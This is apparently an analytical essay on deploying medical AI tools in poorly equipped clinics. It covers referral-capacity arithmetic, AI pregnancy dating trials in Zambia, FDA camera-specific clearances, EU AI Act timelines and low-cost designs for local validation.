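*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* (2026) reports a projected global shortfall of about 10 million health workers by 2030, concentrated where disease is most common. India has about 7 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with about 36 in the United States, according to the IMF's *AI's Healing Powers* (2023).

An AI tool can do worse than the slow care patients would get without it. Most people still get some care where specialists are scarce. Before the AI tools arrived, specialists read Thai patients' retinal photographs and saw Kenyan patients with skin disease, though often after a long wait.

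The shortage also limits what a tool can achieve. One obstacle the IMF article lists for poorer countries is a lack of workers who can turn AI-assisted diagnoses into treatment. A retinal tool, for example, saves sight only if somebody can treat the eye. In a comment below Vota's article, Chris Zielinski asked what the staffing benefit is if a physician has to be present whenever the AI is in use.

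Vota's evidence that the tools beat human care is weaker than his conclusion requires. He cites a Microsoft system that was four times as accurate as physicians, but also a meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference between AI and physicians. Neither result compares a tool on cheap equipment with the nurse who would otherwise decide.

Studies that come closer to comparing a degraded tool with local care can find a large margin. Google's retinal tool beat the usual Thai graders by 23 points of sensitivity on stored photographs, so it could lose 20 points to a worse camera and still catch more disease than they do. But the Heidelberg skin network lost almost 28 points on close-ups, and a loss of that size would exceed the Thai margin. Whether a degraded tool beats local care therefore depends on how far it outperforms that care on good images and how much accuracy it loses on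 the clinic's own equipment, and a clinic that has measured neither can only guess.

### A thousand people and sixty referral places

Even a tool that is better at spotting disease can leave patients worse off. Suppose a district screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have a disease that only the regional hospital can treat. The hospital can see 60 of the 1,000. Nurses now refer the 60 people who worry them most, and 15 of those have the disease.

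The district then adopts a tool with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 85%. It flags 37 or 38 of the 50 cases, while nurses catch only 15 (30%). But it also flags about 142 healthy people, and the hospital still has only 60 places for the 180 people flagged. If the places go to flagged people at random, or to whoever gets there first, each has a one in three chance of being seen, and the hospital finds 12 or 13 cases instead of 15.

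Another 12 or 13 people with the disease have been told they are clear. They may be worse off than the people the nurses didn't refer, if a negative result from a machine makes them slower to come back when symptoms appear. Twenty-five people with the disease have tested positive but don't have an appointment.

The tool does worse because a smaller share of the people it refers have the disease, about one in five compared with one in four for the nurses. When places are scarce, that share matters more than sensitivity.

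The result is easy to reverse. The table gives averages for the 50 people with the disease.

| Arrangement | Seen at the hospital | Flagged, but no place | Cleared or not referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 60 places | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Tool, 60 places at random | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Tool, 120 places at random | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Tool, 180 places | 37.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Tool, threshold raised to flag 60 people | 24 | 0 | 26 |
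| Tool, 60 places to the highest scores | 24 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

With 72 places the tool finds as many cases as the nurses, and with 180 it finds two and a half times as many. The last two rows need no extra places. They assume that the scores follow the same bell curves as in the earlier screening example, so the 60 people with the highest scores include about 24 with the disease. Seeing the people with the highest scores first is better than raising the threshold, because it finds the same number of cases and puts the other flagged people on a waiting list instead of telling them they are well.

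Cheap equipment can spoil both repairs. If a noisy probe blurs the difference between sick and healthy people, the highest scores become a less reliable guide to who is sick. Scores can also rise across the board, as they seemed to in Rafferty and Rajan's chest X-ray test, where one network's specificity fell to 17.5%. A tool like that would flag about 833 of the 1,000 people. Filling the 60 places at random from that group would find three or four cases, hardly more than a lottery among all 1,000 would. The queue also grows if the clinic refers everyone whose image is refused.

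ICTworks' *5 Questions to Ask of Every Digital Health AI Solution Design* reports a similar warning from primary-care researchers that a model can improve its score while generating inappropriate referrals. It advises donors to ask for referral rates and consultation times as well as accuracy. A district can do a first check without a trial by comparing its number of referral places with the number of people the tool is likely to flag.

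### What waiting costs

Delay often does lead to deaths, and the same example shows how many cases it can miss. Suppose the district sees 1,000 people every month. It thinks the tool will either find 22.5 more cases a month than the nurses do, as it would with 180 places, or 2.5 fewer, as it would with 60 places filled at random. A three-month test before launch would mean finding about 68 fewer cases if the tool helps. Launching at once would mean finding 90 fewer if it doesn't help and nobody notices for three years. On these figures, testing first finds more cases on average only if the chance that the tool helps is below about 57%, so a district that was 80% sure it helps would do better to launch.

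The argument that a weaker tool is better than none is strong when the likely gain is large and the likely loss is small. But this comparison leaves out the harm of false reassurance and the options between launching everywhere and launching nowhere. The district could start in a few clinics and compare them with the rest, or run the tool for some weeks without showing nurses its results.

A trial can itself bring care to people who would not otherwise have had it, which weakens the claim that waiting for evidence denies access. In a 2024 trial of AI pregnancy dating, described below, every woman who took part in Lusaka was scanned by a trained sonographer on a good machine as well as with the tool under test.

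The ICTworks article accepts that refusing to deploy AI has ethical drawbacks, but objects that the urgency argument "has been weaponized" to justify expanding the use of tools that have not been shown to merit it. An urgent need for these tools is a reason to test them quickly.

### The HIV trials and double standards

A company that offers a poor country a tool too inaccurate for a rich one can be accused of valuing some patients less than others. Medical researchers have faced the same accusation, most famously in a dispute over HIV trials in the 1990s.

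In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine, given to women during pregnancy and labour and then to their newborns, cut the transmission of HIV from mother to child from about 25% to 8%. The full course cost roughly $800 and included a drip during labour, so most poor countries could not provide it. Researchers therefore tested shorter, cheaper courses in Africa and Asia, and in many of these trials they gave the comparison group a placebo.

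In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the US advocacy group Public Citizen criticized the placebo-controlled trials of short drug courses to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. They argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that researchers were withholding a treatment they knew to work, which no ethics board would have allowed in the United States. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, the heads of the two US government health agencies behind much of the research, replied in the same journal that most women in the host countries got no treatment, so the useful question was whether a short course was better than none. A trial in Bangkok soon found that it was, with transmission of about 9% with the short course and 19% with the placebo.

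The dispute was over the comparator, meaning what people would get without the thing under test. Lurie and Wolfe compared the women's care with the best available anywhere, while Varmus and Satcher compared it with the care available locally. For a decision about deployment, the local comparator is the right one, because a better scan at a Boston hospital does not help a woman who would otherwise have none.

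But this reply is not enough to justify early deployment. Varmus and Satcher appealed to local care to defend a controlled trial in the countries that would use the result. By the same reasoning, a health ministry should still measure an AI tool's performance, using its own nurses as the comparison.

The critics are also partly right that local care is not fixed. Zidovudine was unaffordable partly because of its price, and a clinic may lack a dermoscope because a funder chose to spend the money elsewhere. A fair comparison therefore includes whatever else the same money could buy. In the district above, the hospital would find only two more cases with 60 extra places and no tool if nurses filled those places at random, but nine more with the tool and no extra places if it saw the highest-scoring patients first. The tool is the better purchase there, provided its scores remain accurate on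 the local equipment. For a different disease, a nurse or a bus service might be the better purchase.

### A lower target and weaker evidence

Comparing a tool with the care otherwise available locally can justify a lower accuracy target in a poorer place, but it doesn't justify weaker evidence that the tool meets that target.

The distinction has a practical side, because a lower target is usually cheaper to test. Suppose nurses catch 30% of cases and a tool on local equipment really catches 60%. The number of people with the disease needed to show the difference is roughly

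*n* = (*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the sensitivity to beat, *p*₁ is the tool's true sensitivity, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for the usual error rates. That gives about 20 people with the disease, or 400 people screened if one in 20 has it. A hospital that already catches 90% and wants to show that a tool catches 95% needs about 240 cases, or 4,800 people. Where care is worst, a tool that really helps should therefore be quick to confirm. The test would still have to count false alarms, since the referral example turned on them.

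### Blind sweeps in Zambia and North Carolina

Dukor (2026), a physician in Nigeria, writes in *Artificial intelligence in radiology and global health equity* that the first test a patient gets is rarely the best one and usually the one they can afford. She suggests building AI that works with "noisy" low-cost equipment. Researchers at the University of North Carolina and in Zambia had already built such AI for dating pregnancies, which in much of the world depends on the woman's memory of her last period.

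Between 2018 and 2021, researchers recruited 4,695 pregnant women in North Carolina and Lusaka. Sonographers measured each fetus in the standard way and also recorded blind sweeps, passing the probe across the abdomen along set lines. They used hospital machines of several makes and a cheap, battery-powered handheld probe from Butterfly Network. The model was trained from the start on sweeps from both kinds of equipment, about 110,000 in total.

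The team published its first results in 2022. In the main test, the model's average error was 3.9 days, against 4.7 for the sonographers' standard measurements. In a second test, closer to how clinics would use the tool, a Zambian nurse midwife with no ultrasound training scanned 249 women with the cheap probe, and the model's error was 4.9 days. Sonographers using hospital machines on the same women had an error of 5.4 days, so the cheap probe probably does not explain the rise from 3.9. Dating by the last period, which most Zambian clinics rely on, was off by 17.4 days on average.

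In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024) then tested the finished product on 400 new women, half in Lusaka and half in Chapel Hill. They established each pregnancy's true age with an internal scan before 14 weeks. Later, at randomly chosen dates, a novice with one day of training used the handheld probe, and a sonographer measured the fetus on a high-specification machine. Neither knew the true age or the other's result. The researchers had decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent if their average errors differed by less than two days.

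| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | Novice with AI and handheld probe | Sonographer with hospital machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 27 | 399 | 3.2 days | 3.0 days |
| 28 to 36 | 359 | 6.1 days | 7.1 days |
| 37 to 40 | 175 | 11.5 days | 9.1 days |

The tool met the target up to 36 weeks of pregnancy. After that it did worse than the sonographers, and Stringer and colleagues advise against using it at term. Relative to the sonographers in each place, it did no worse in Zambia than in North Carolina. It also more than halved the error of local practice, where estimates were off by 7.4 days when based on the last menstrual period and by 7.1 days when based on a tape measurement of the abdomen.

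Dating by last menstrual period was much more accurate in the 2024 trial than in the 2022 test, probably because the women had joined early in pregnancy, when they could still remember the date well, and half of them were American. The 2024 figures may therefore understate the tool's benefit for a woman who first comes to a clinic at six months. The trial also excluded twins, women with a body mass index of 40 or more and fetuses with known abnormalities, so it provides little evidence about some of the pregnancies that most need attention.

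A hospital-trained model was out by 16 mm on fetal heads scanned with a handheld probe. Cheap equipment probably did so well here because the training data included the cheap probe, the software made the novice repeat poor sweeps, and it ran on a tablet without needing a connection. Only one of the 400 women in the main comparison got no estimate.

Other teams may be able to make the approach work. The system in *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* was trained only on sonographers' sweeps, but it remained accurate when novices with eight hours of training did the scanning. But local tests are rare. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of AI pregnancy dating in which one of 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country. *Prospective accuracy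 study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a pending test of a rival tool, trained on scans from Australia, India and the UK, on 969 women in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

### One tool, two uses

The university licensed its model to Butterfly, and the FDA (2026) cleared the product for sale in the United States in March 2026. The label covers single pregnancies from 16 to 37 weeks and states that the result is "not intended to be used for prenatal management and/or delivery planning". Midwives in Zambia use the result for almost exactly that. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme with the health ministry in six clinics in Lusaka Province, where nurses, midwives and clinical officers scan women and write the estimated due date on the antenatal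 card to guide the women's care.

The evidence for the Zambian use is stronger than the evidence Butterfly gave the FDA. Butterfly's test covered 111 American women, 94 of them scanned at the company's own offices. Physicians and sonographers did all the scanning, and the reference standard was the date of the last period. The 2024 trial was larger, used novices and an early scan as the reference, and recruited half its women in Lusaka. The apparent double standard reflects a difference in the alternatives. An American woman can usually have a standard scan, while the pilot's rural clinics had no obstetric ultrasound on site. The same accuracy can therefore be enough to guide care in Zambia and add little in the United States.

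The FDA documents also show why a tool needs evidence from the hardware it runs on. Butterfly scanned the same women with two of its probes, the iQ+ from the 2024 trial and the newer iQ3, and the iQ3 estimates averaged 1.6 to 3.6 days younger, depending on the stage of pregnancy. These differences are within the limits Butterfly had set, but the largest is bigger than the tool's average error in the second trimester.

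Starting two clinics at a time, as the Zambian programme did, lets a health service learn without making every clinic wait. The programme's evaluation, which began in June 2024, covers whether staff and patients accept the scans, whether clinics can fit them in, and whether staff carry them out as planned. It does not measure accuracy in daily use or the health of mothers and babies, and better information does not always lead to better outcomes. First Look, a randomised trial in five countries including Zambia, reported in 2018 that adding basic ultrasound to antenatal care had not reduced deaths or severe complications. Staff in that trial had no AI, and they were looking for complications as well as dating pregnancies. An accurate due date can help a midwife time steroids for an early birth, but only if the clinic has the steroids.

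## What current rules require before deployment

Regulators in the United States and Europe make developers prove that a medical AI tool works before they sell it, and some approvals limit the tool to specific cameras. Clinics face much lighter requirements. The EU's duties for clinics are the most direct, but they will not apply to medical tools until August 2028 at the earliest.

### Retinal tools and their listed cameras

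In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a tool that checks photographs for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor reading them. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary, shows that the authorisation covers one camera, the desktop Topcon NW400. The label includes a warning not to submit images from any other camera.

The decision also created a rule for every later product of the same kind. That US federal regulation, eCFR's *Retinal diagnostic software device*, requires developers to describe how the camera's characteristics are likely to affect performance, set minimum specifications, and measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera. A similar eCFR rule for radiology software requires enough test cases from each important subgroup, including groups defined by how staff took the images.

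IDx tested its tool on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%, above the preset targets of 85.0% and 82.5%. Those figures cover 819 of the 892 people who completed the study. The specialists who set the reference standard could not grade the images of 40 people, and the tool gave no result for another 33. The developer reported that the tool could analyse 96.1% of patients, excluding the 40 whose images the specialists could not grade.

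The label protects patients who get no result from the tool by instructing the clinic to photograph them again at once or refer them. It also warns that a patient who still gets no result after eye drops have widened the pupil may have sight-threatening disease or a cataract.

AEYE-DS, a rival tool, shows what a developer has to do to add a handheld camera. The FDA first cleared it on 10 November 2022, for use with the Topcon NW400 only. In April 2024 the agency cleared the same algorithm for the handheld Optomed Aurora. The table compares the results in the developers' submissions.

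| Tool and camera | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, Topcon desktop | 87.4% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| AEYE-DS, Topcon desktop | 93% | 91% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora handheld, study 1 | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| AEYE-DS, Aurora handheld, study 2 | 93% | 89% | 99% |

The two handheld studies enrolled 317 and 362 people in the United States, and novices took the handheld photographs. The reference standard came from other images, which a professional photographer took and a separate centre graded. These were wide-field pictures taken through dilated pupils and a cross-sectional scan of each retina.

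Only about 12% of the participants had the disease, roughly 40 people in each study. The 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity start at 79% and 80%, so neither study alone rules out a sizeable loss of sensitivity, although two similar results make one less likely. The desktop and handheld figures also come from different patients. In the second study, only 53% of the people the tool flagged had the disease, so a clinic with few specialists would have to plan for many false positives.

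AEYE also tested whether two units of the same camera model agree, which the comparison of cheap voice recorders did not do. Three novices repeatedly photographed 21 people with two Aurora cameras, and the results matched in 60 of 62 comparisons.

This is good evidence that a retinal tool can move to a smaller camera without losing much accuracy. However, participants had up to six attempts to submit usable images, and a quarter of participants in the second study needed more than one. The Aurora is also a purpose-built medical camera, so the result does not extend to a lens clipped onto an old phone.

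Other clearances also name specific cameras. FDA's *Indications for Use* for EyeArt, another retinal tool, lists the Topcon NW400 and two versions of the Canon CR-2. The Canon in the São Paulo study belongs to the same family, but the list does not include the cheaper Nikon. iPredict-DR, which FDA cleared on 2 July 2026, works with the iCare DRSplus camera, according to Fierce Biotech.

A clinic can also wrongly assume that two FDA-cleared products are cleared for use together. In December 2025 the FDA cleared Fundus On Phone, a retinal camera from the Indian company Remidio, as an ophthalmic camera, which is a different category from diagnostic software such as AEYE-DS. A clinic could buy both products and use them in a combination that the FDA had not reviewed.

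A developer that wants to add cheaper cameras doesn't always need a new application for each one. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the tests a new camera must pass, and the developer can add any camera that passes them.

### What an American clinic owes its patients

The FDA regulates the companies that make and sell devices. US law lets practitioners use a legally marketed device in ways its label does not cover, so a doctor who runs a retinal tool on an unlisted camera does not normally break FDA rules. The doctor still faces the negligence claims described earlier.

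Health providers have a separate duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The section bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper checklists. Since 1 May 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

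In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that treated discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination, but it left the duty concerning race, age and disability in place.

The rule covers cheap equipment only indirectly, because neither the make of a camera nor a patient's income is a protected characteristic. If a rural clinic's old camera makes a tool less accurate for all its patients, they are worse off than patients in the city, but the clinic has not discriminated under this rule. A claim is more plausible when the equipment fails one protected group more often. For example, Google's retinal tool rejected photographs from Indian patients over 60 more than twice as often as those from younger people. A US provider that saw such a pattern and did nothing about the rejected patients could face an age discrimination complaint, though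 it might argue that cataracts, not the tool, explain the difference.

When the health department published the rule, it listed factors it might consider in judging whether a provider's efforts were reasonable. They include the provider's size and resources, and whether it used the tool under the conditions that the developer intended and regulators approved. A small clinic using an unlisted camera would therefore do badly on conditions of use but might get some allowance for its size and resources.

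### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that helps diagnose disease counts as a medical device, and its manufacturer must state the minimum hardware and network it needs. For software that runs on phones and tablets, the manufacturer must also take into account the conditions of use, including changes in light and noise. In most cases, an independent assessor called a notified body must certify the software before it is sold.

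The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A medical AI tool is high-risk if its product rules require review by a notified body, so most tools that read retinal or skin images will qualify. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| Party | Duty under the AI Act | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Use training and test data that reflect the setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires | 10 |
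| Provider | Give instructions that state the accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, the input the system needs | 13 |
| Provider | Achieve suitable accuracy and make the system as resilient as possible to faults in its surroundings | 15 |
| Deployer | Use the system according to the instructions | 26(1) |
| Deployer | Make sure input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as the deployer controls them | 26(4) |
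| Deployer | Monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use if it may be dangerous | 26(5) |

Article 10 comes closest to addressing the problem of premium data. A developer that sells a skin tool to village clinics could not easily defend a test set consisting only of images from a university hospital. But the duty depends on the tool's intended purpose, which the developer writes. If the instructions restrict the tool to two phones and one lens, the developer needs data only from that equipment.

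The duty to follow the instructions is the clearest one for a clinic with an unlisted camera. The duty on input data is harder to apply, because "representative" suits a collection of records better than one patient's photograph, and no court has yet decided whether a sharp picture from an unapproved phone counts as relevant input. This duty also covers only data the deployer controls. A clinic chooses its camera, but an advice service that takes calls on people's own phones does not choose the microphones, so the duty is weakest where users supply the equipment.

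### Postponed dates and the medical device reform

None of the duties in the table yet binds a clinic that uses a medical device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new compliance dates. High-risk systems in areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. The standards bodies have published only one such standard for high-risk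 systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the others, so developers do not yet have an agreed way to measure robustness to a poor camera.

A tool that is already on sale in 2028 will generally be exempt from the new duties until its developer changes the design significantly. A clinic could therefore use an old version with an old camera for years after the deadline.

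The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding. A clinic could meet the new requirement with a training session that doesn't cover which cameras the tool accepts.

The AI Act's duties for medical devices may change again before they start to apply. An annex to the Act lists other product laws in two sections. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, which include those for medical devices, but its requirements reach Section B products only through later changes to those products' own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, and left medical devices in Section A. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product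 law already gives equal protection.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a reform of the medical device rules, would move medical devices to Section B as well. Redacción Médica reported on 25 November 2026 that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026). The reform cannot become law unless the member states' governments agree to it.

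Supporters of moving medical devices out of Section A can point out that developers would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules, and that the device rules already require clinical evidence. But patients of poorly equipped clinics would be among those who lose protection. The device rules mainly bind manufacturers, while Article 26 of the AI Act applies to clinics. If medical devices leave Section A and the device rules don't add an equivalent duty, clinics will have no direct obligation under the AI Act to check their own input data.

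### Conditions on DERM in England

A health service can add conditions after a product is legally on sale, as in England. In 2025 NICE recommended DERM, the skin-cancer tool with the approved list of phones and lenses, for conditional use. NHS services may use it for three years to assess lesions in adults urgently referred for suspected skin cancer, provided they collect the evidence NICE has asked for. NICE concluded that Moleanalyzer pro, the network that missed many melanomas on close-up photographs in Heidelberg, needed more research.

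NHS England advises services to begin with a second read, in which a clinician also looks at the images before the patient is given the all-clear. It also advises a second read for people with black or brown skin, because there is less evidence about how well the tool works for them.

These conditions shift the burden of uncertainty from the patient to the health service, which pays for the extra reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions photographed with a dermoscope, DERM cleared 737. While every cleared lesion gets a second read, dermatologists look at all 737, so the service saves little of their time. The saving becomes large once most patients no longer need a second read.

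A second read can also catch a local equipment problem, such as a scratched lens, if the reader notices that the images look wrong. But it cannot recover detail missing from the photograph, and it needs a dermatologist, so it can't serve as a general safeguard in the Kenyan counties where health workers tried the WHO's skin app.

### Countries that rely on foreign approvals

The World Health Organization's 2023 guidance, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, asks regulators to look for a test on independent data that represent the population and setting where the tool will operate. This is almost exactly the right test for a tool used with a cheap handheld probe in a district clinic. The guidance also suggests stricter clinical evidence for riskier tools and close monitoring after launch. However, it is not binding, and a small regulator may have no staff who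 can assess a validation study.

Many regulators save scarce expert time through reliance, which means giving weight to another authority's assessment instead of repeating it. Patients also get products sooner. Under WHO's guidelines on reliance, the national authority is responsible for its own decision and should check that the product is the same as the one the other authority assessed.

Under India's Medical Devices Rules 2017, an importer can generally get a licence without a clinical investigation in India if the device has a certificate showing that it is legally on sale in the United States, Britain, an EU country, Canada, Australia or Japan. For a device with no equivalent on the Indian market, the regulator can waive the Indian investigation if, among other conditions, there is no reason to expect the device to perform differently in the Indian population. That condition concerns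 patients' bodies and does not mention cameras, probes or the electricity supply.

South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, asks for proof that higher-risk devices already have approval from one of several foreign authorities, including those of the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Japan and Brazil. In 2025 SAHPRA issued a guideline for AI-enabled devices, and India's regulator published draft guidance on medical software. Both regulators ask for more detail on how developers build and test these products. Developers who have to explain their test data are more likely to reveal that it all came from one make of scanner, but guidelines do not replace the import rules.

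Suppose an importer brings AEYE-DS to a country that accepts FDA clearances. The foreign approval shows that the product is legal and names its manufacturer, but the restriction to two cameras appears in a separate statement, the indications for use. If the local licence repeats the restriction and an inspector checks it, it still applies in practice. If the licence gives only the product's name, the importer can sell the software to clinics with other cameras, which would then have a licensed tool with no evidence that it works on their images.

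WHO's test of sameness could close this gap if regulators applied it to the whole chain from lens to result. Medicines are the same product if they have the same ingredients, made to the same quality, but the same image-reading software can behave like a different product on a different camera, as the São Paulo retinal study suggests. A regulator that relies on the FDA could copy the list of cameras into its own licence with very little work, and ask for local evidence only when an importer wants to add a camera.

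The conditions of the original test are harder to reproduce. AEYE-DS sends its photographs to a server over a secure internet connection. In the American studies, 99% of patients got a usable result. A clinic that buys an Aurora camera and follows the label exactly could still get results for far fewer patients because of power cuts, cataracts or a weak signal.

Relying on approvals from elsewhere remains sensible for many countries, since the alternative is often a long delay or no review at all. But such an approval shows only that an AI tool works on certain equipment, and the importing country also needs to know whether its clinics have that equipment.

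### Speech and advice tools

A speech recogniser that a farmer uses on a phone normally needs no approval before launch. Whether medical device law applies depends on what the developer intends the product to do, and general transcription is not a medical purpose. If a nurse dictates a drug dose into an ordinary recogniser and it writes the wrong number, the error may harm the patient as much as a misread scan would, but the developer never had to test the recogniser for that use.

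US law also exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a retinal tool needs clearance while a text-based adviser may not.

The AI Act requires almost as little of these tools. Farming advice is not on its list of high-risk uses, so a service such as FarmerChat would mainly have to tell European users that they are dealing with an AI system. Systems that classify emergency calls are on the list, so a speech recogniser built into one would have to meet accuracy and robustness rules from December 2027. The same recogniser in an advice line for farmers would not, even if callers to both services used equally poor microphones.

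The lighter treatment is defensible because most speech errors do little harm, and licensing every voice service would keep many free ones from starting. But the categories depend more on the type of product than on the size of the possible loss. A farmer who sprays the wrong pesticide after a misheard question can be poisoned, and in most countries no authority will have asked for the word error rate on cheap phones. General laws on consumer protection and negligence still apply, but mostly after the harm has happened.

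### A clinic whose equipment is not on the list

A clinic that owns an unlisted camera has few lawful ways to get it approved. It can ask the developer to test and add the camera, but the developer has little reason to do so for a small customer. In the EU, a hospital can also modify a device for its own patients if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs, among other strict conditions. It must document its reasons and may not pass the modified device to another organisation. A rural clinic is unlikely to have the staff for this. The clinic could also join a formal research study with ethical approval, which gives patients information and oversight that routine use lacks.

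If the clinic uses an unlisted camera anyway, regulators may never learn of it. None of the rules described here requires software to reject images from such a camera. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but doctors' offices, one of the settings retinal tools are designed for, are exempt. Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the error.

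These rules assign duties to those who make, import, sell or use the product, so the funder that chose the camera has none. An aid agency can pay for 200 unlisted cameras and an approved AI tool in the same grant without having to show that they work together.

Developers don't have to test their tools on cheap equipment. A company can meet the FDA's requirement by listing one expensive camera and proving that its tool works on it, and listing more cameras would require more studies. The company also doesn't have to tell clinics that can't afford the listed camera how the tool would perform on the one they own.

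## What a deployer should test, and who should pay

None of these rules requires anyone to test a tool on a particular clinic's equipment. A deployer can do this testing in stages. The early stages take hours, need no laboratory, and can reveal a problem before anyone pays for the expensive ones.

### Checks that need no diagnoses

The cheapest check is for the clinic to compare the input specification with the make and model of its camera or probe, the software version, the file format, the connection and the operator's training. This can show that nobody has tested the combination. For example, WHO recommends software that detects tuberculosis on digital chest X-rays, but WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* calls its applicability to older film X-rays unknown. A clinic that photographs films on a light box is therefore working without evidence that the software applies to them.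 If the specification names no devices, the clinic can ask the developer for accuracy figures by device.

A clinic can run the tool on its next 100 patients and count how many get no result, including those whose image never reached the server. This can reveal some faults that a specification won't show, such as a scratched lens, a dim room or software that squashes the image. If 20 of the 100 patients get no result, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. That is enough to show a problem if the developer reported 4%, but not to tell 15% from 25%. If 80 of 400 patients get no result, the range narrows to about 16% to 24%.

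The clinic should also count the people the tool flags to estimate how many referral places it will need. An unexpected number is a warning, though the clinic can't identify the cause from the number alone. Voice services seldom reject a recording, so their deployers can instead count dropped calls, empty transcripts and callers who ask the same question twice.

### The same people on two devices

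If the clinic's device is not on the developer's approved list, the clinic can borrow an approved one for a few weeks and record the same patients on both. Suppose that, for 100 patients, the tool gives the same answer on both devices for 88, flags ten only on the approved device and flags two only on the local one. If the devices were equivalent, the 12 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The local device is probably lowering the scores.

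Comparing scores gives more information than comparing yes-or-no answers. If the difference between a person's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.10, 50 people are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.03. A new threshold can correct a steady difference, much as a constant did for the handheld ultrasound model of Gao and colleagues.

This check can miss the errors of a camera that blurs small lesions. Those errors occur in patients who have the disease, and if one patient in 20 has it, only about five of the 100 are sick. The clinic should therefore also invite some patients whose diagnosis it already knows. It should not try to fix the model by training it on a few local images, since that made the ultrasound model worse.

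Taking a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, so testers can instead compare a digital file with a photograph of the same X-ray printed on film. *Bridging the analog divide* (2026) did this with 1,466 chest X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. Genki, tuberculosis software that accepts both formats, gave the photographs significantly higher scores, but its AUROC did not differ significantly between the two. A screening programme that chose its threshold on digital files and then switched to photographed film would send more people for laboratory tests without knowing why.

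### Measuring sensitivity

None of these checks shows how many sick people the tool finds. For that, the testers need a reference standard, applied to everyone, including the people the tool clears or rejects. The number of true cases they need is

*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

where *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points, they need 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 true cases. If 5% of patients have the disease, they have to test about 2,800 people. If only 0.5% have it, they have to test nearly 28,000.

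WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit for tuberculosis programmes, assumes $13 for each laboratory test, so 2,800 tests would cost about $36,000 before salaries, transport and roughly $1,000 for ethics approval. A site processing ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need 14 months.

For the same sensitivity, widening the margin to 10 points reduces the sample to 35 cases, or 700 people at 5% prevalence. A sample that size cannot distinguish 90% from 85%, but it would detect a fall to 60%, the kind of loss the Heidelberg skin network had on close-up photographs.

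### Cheaper designs for small clinics

A clinic with 30 patients a week would take almost two years to see 2,800 people. It can join other clinics, and WHO accepts several sites in one study as long as they share the same setting and kind of patient. The equipment should match too, because an average can hide one bad machine. If a tool catches 92% of cases in nine clinics and 60% in the tenth, the pooled figure is still about 89%. Ten clinics that share 139 cases have about 14 each, so the tool would miss five or six at the tenth clinic and about one at each of the others. Somebody who looks at each site separately would notice the difference.

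Another option is an enriched sample, which has a much higher proportion of sick people than the clinic normally sees. Testers pick people already known to have the disease and a similar number who do not. By WHO's figures, 138 of each are enough, a total of 276 instead of 2,760. The laboratory bill falls to about $3,600, or less because the known cases have already been tested.

WHO arrived at its figure of 138 people without the disease by assuming that specificity is also about 90%. If specificity is nearer 70%, as it often is for tuberculosis software, testing 138 people gives a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points, and reducing that to 5 points takes 323 people.

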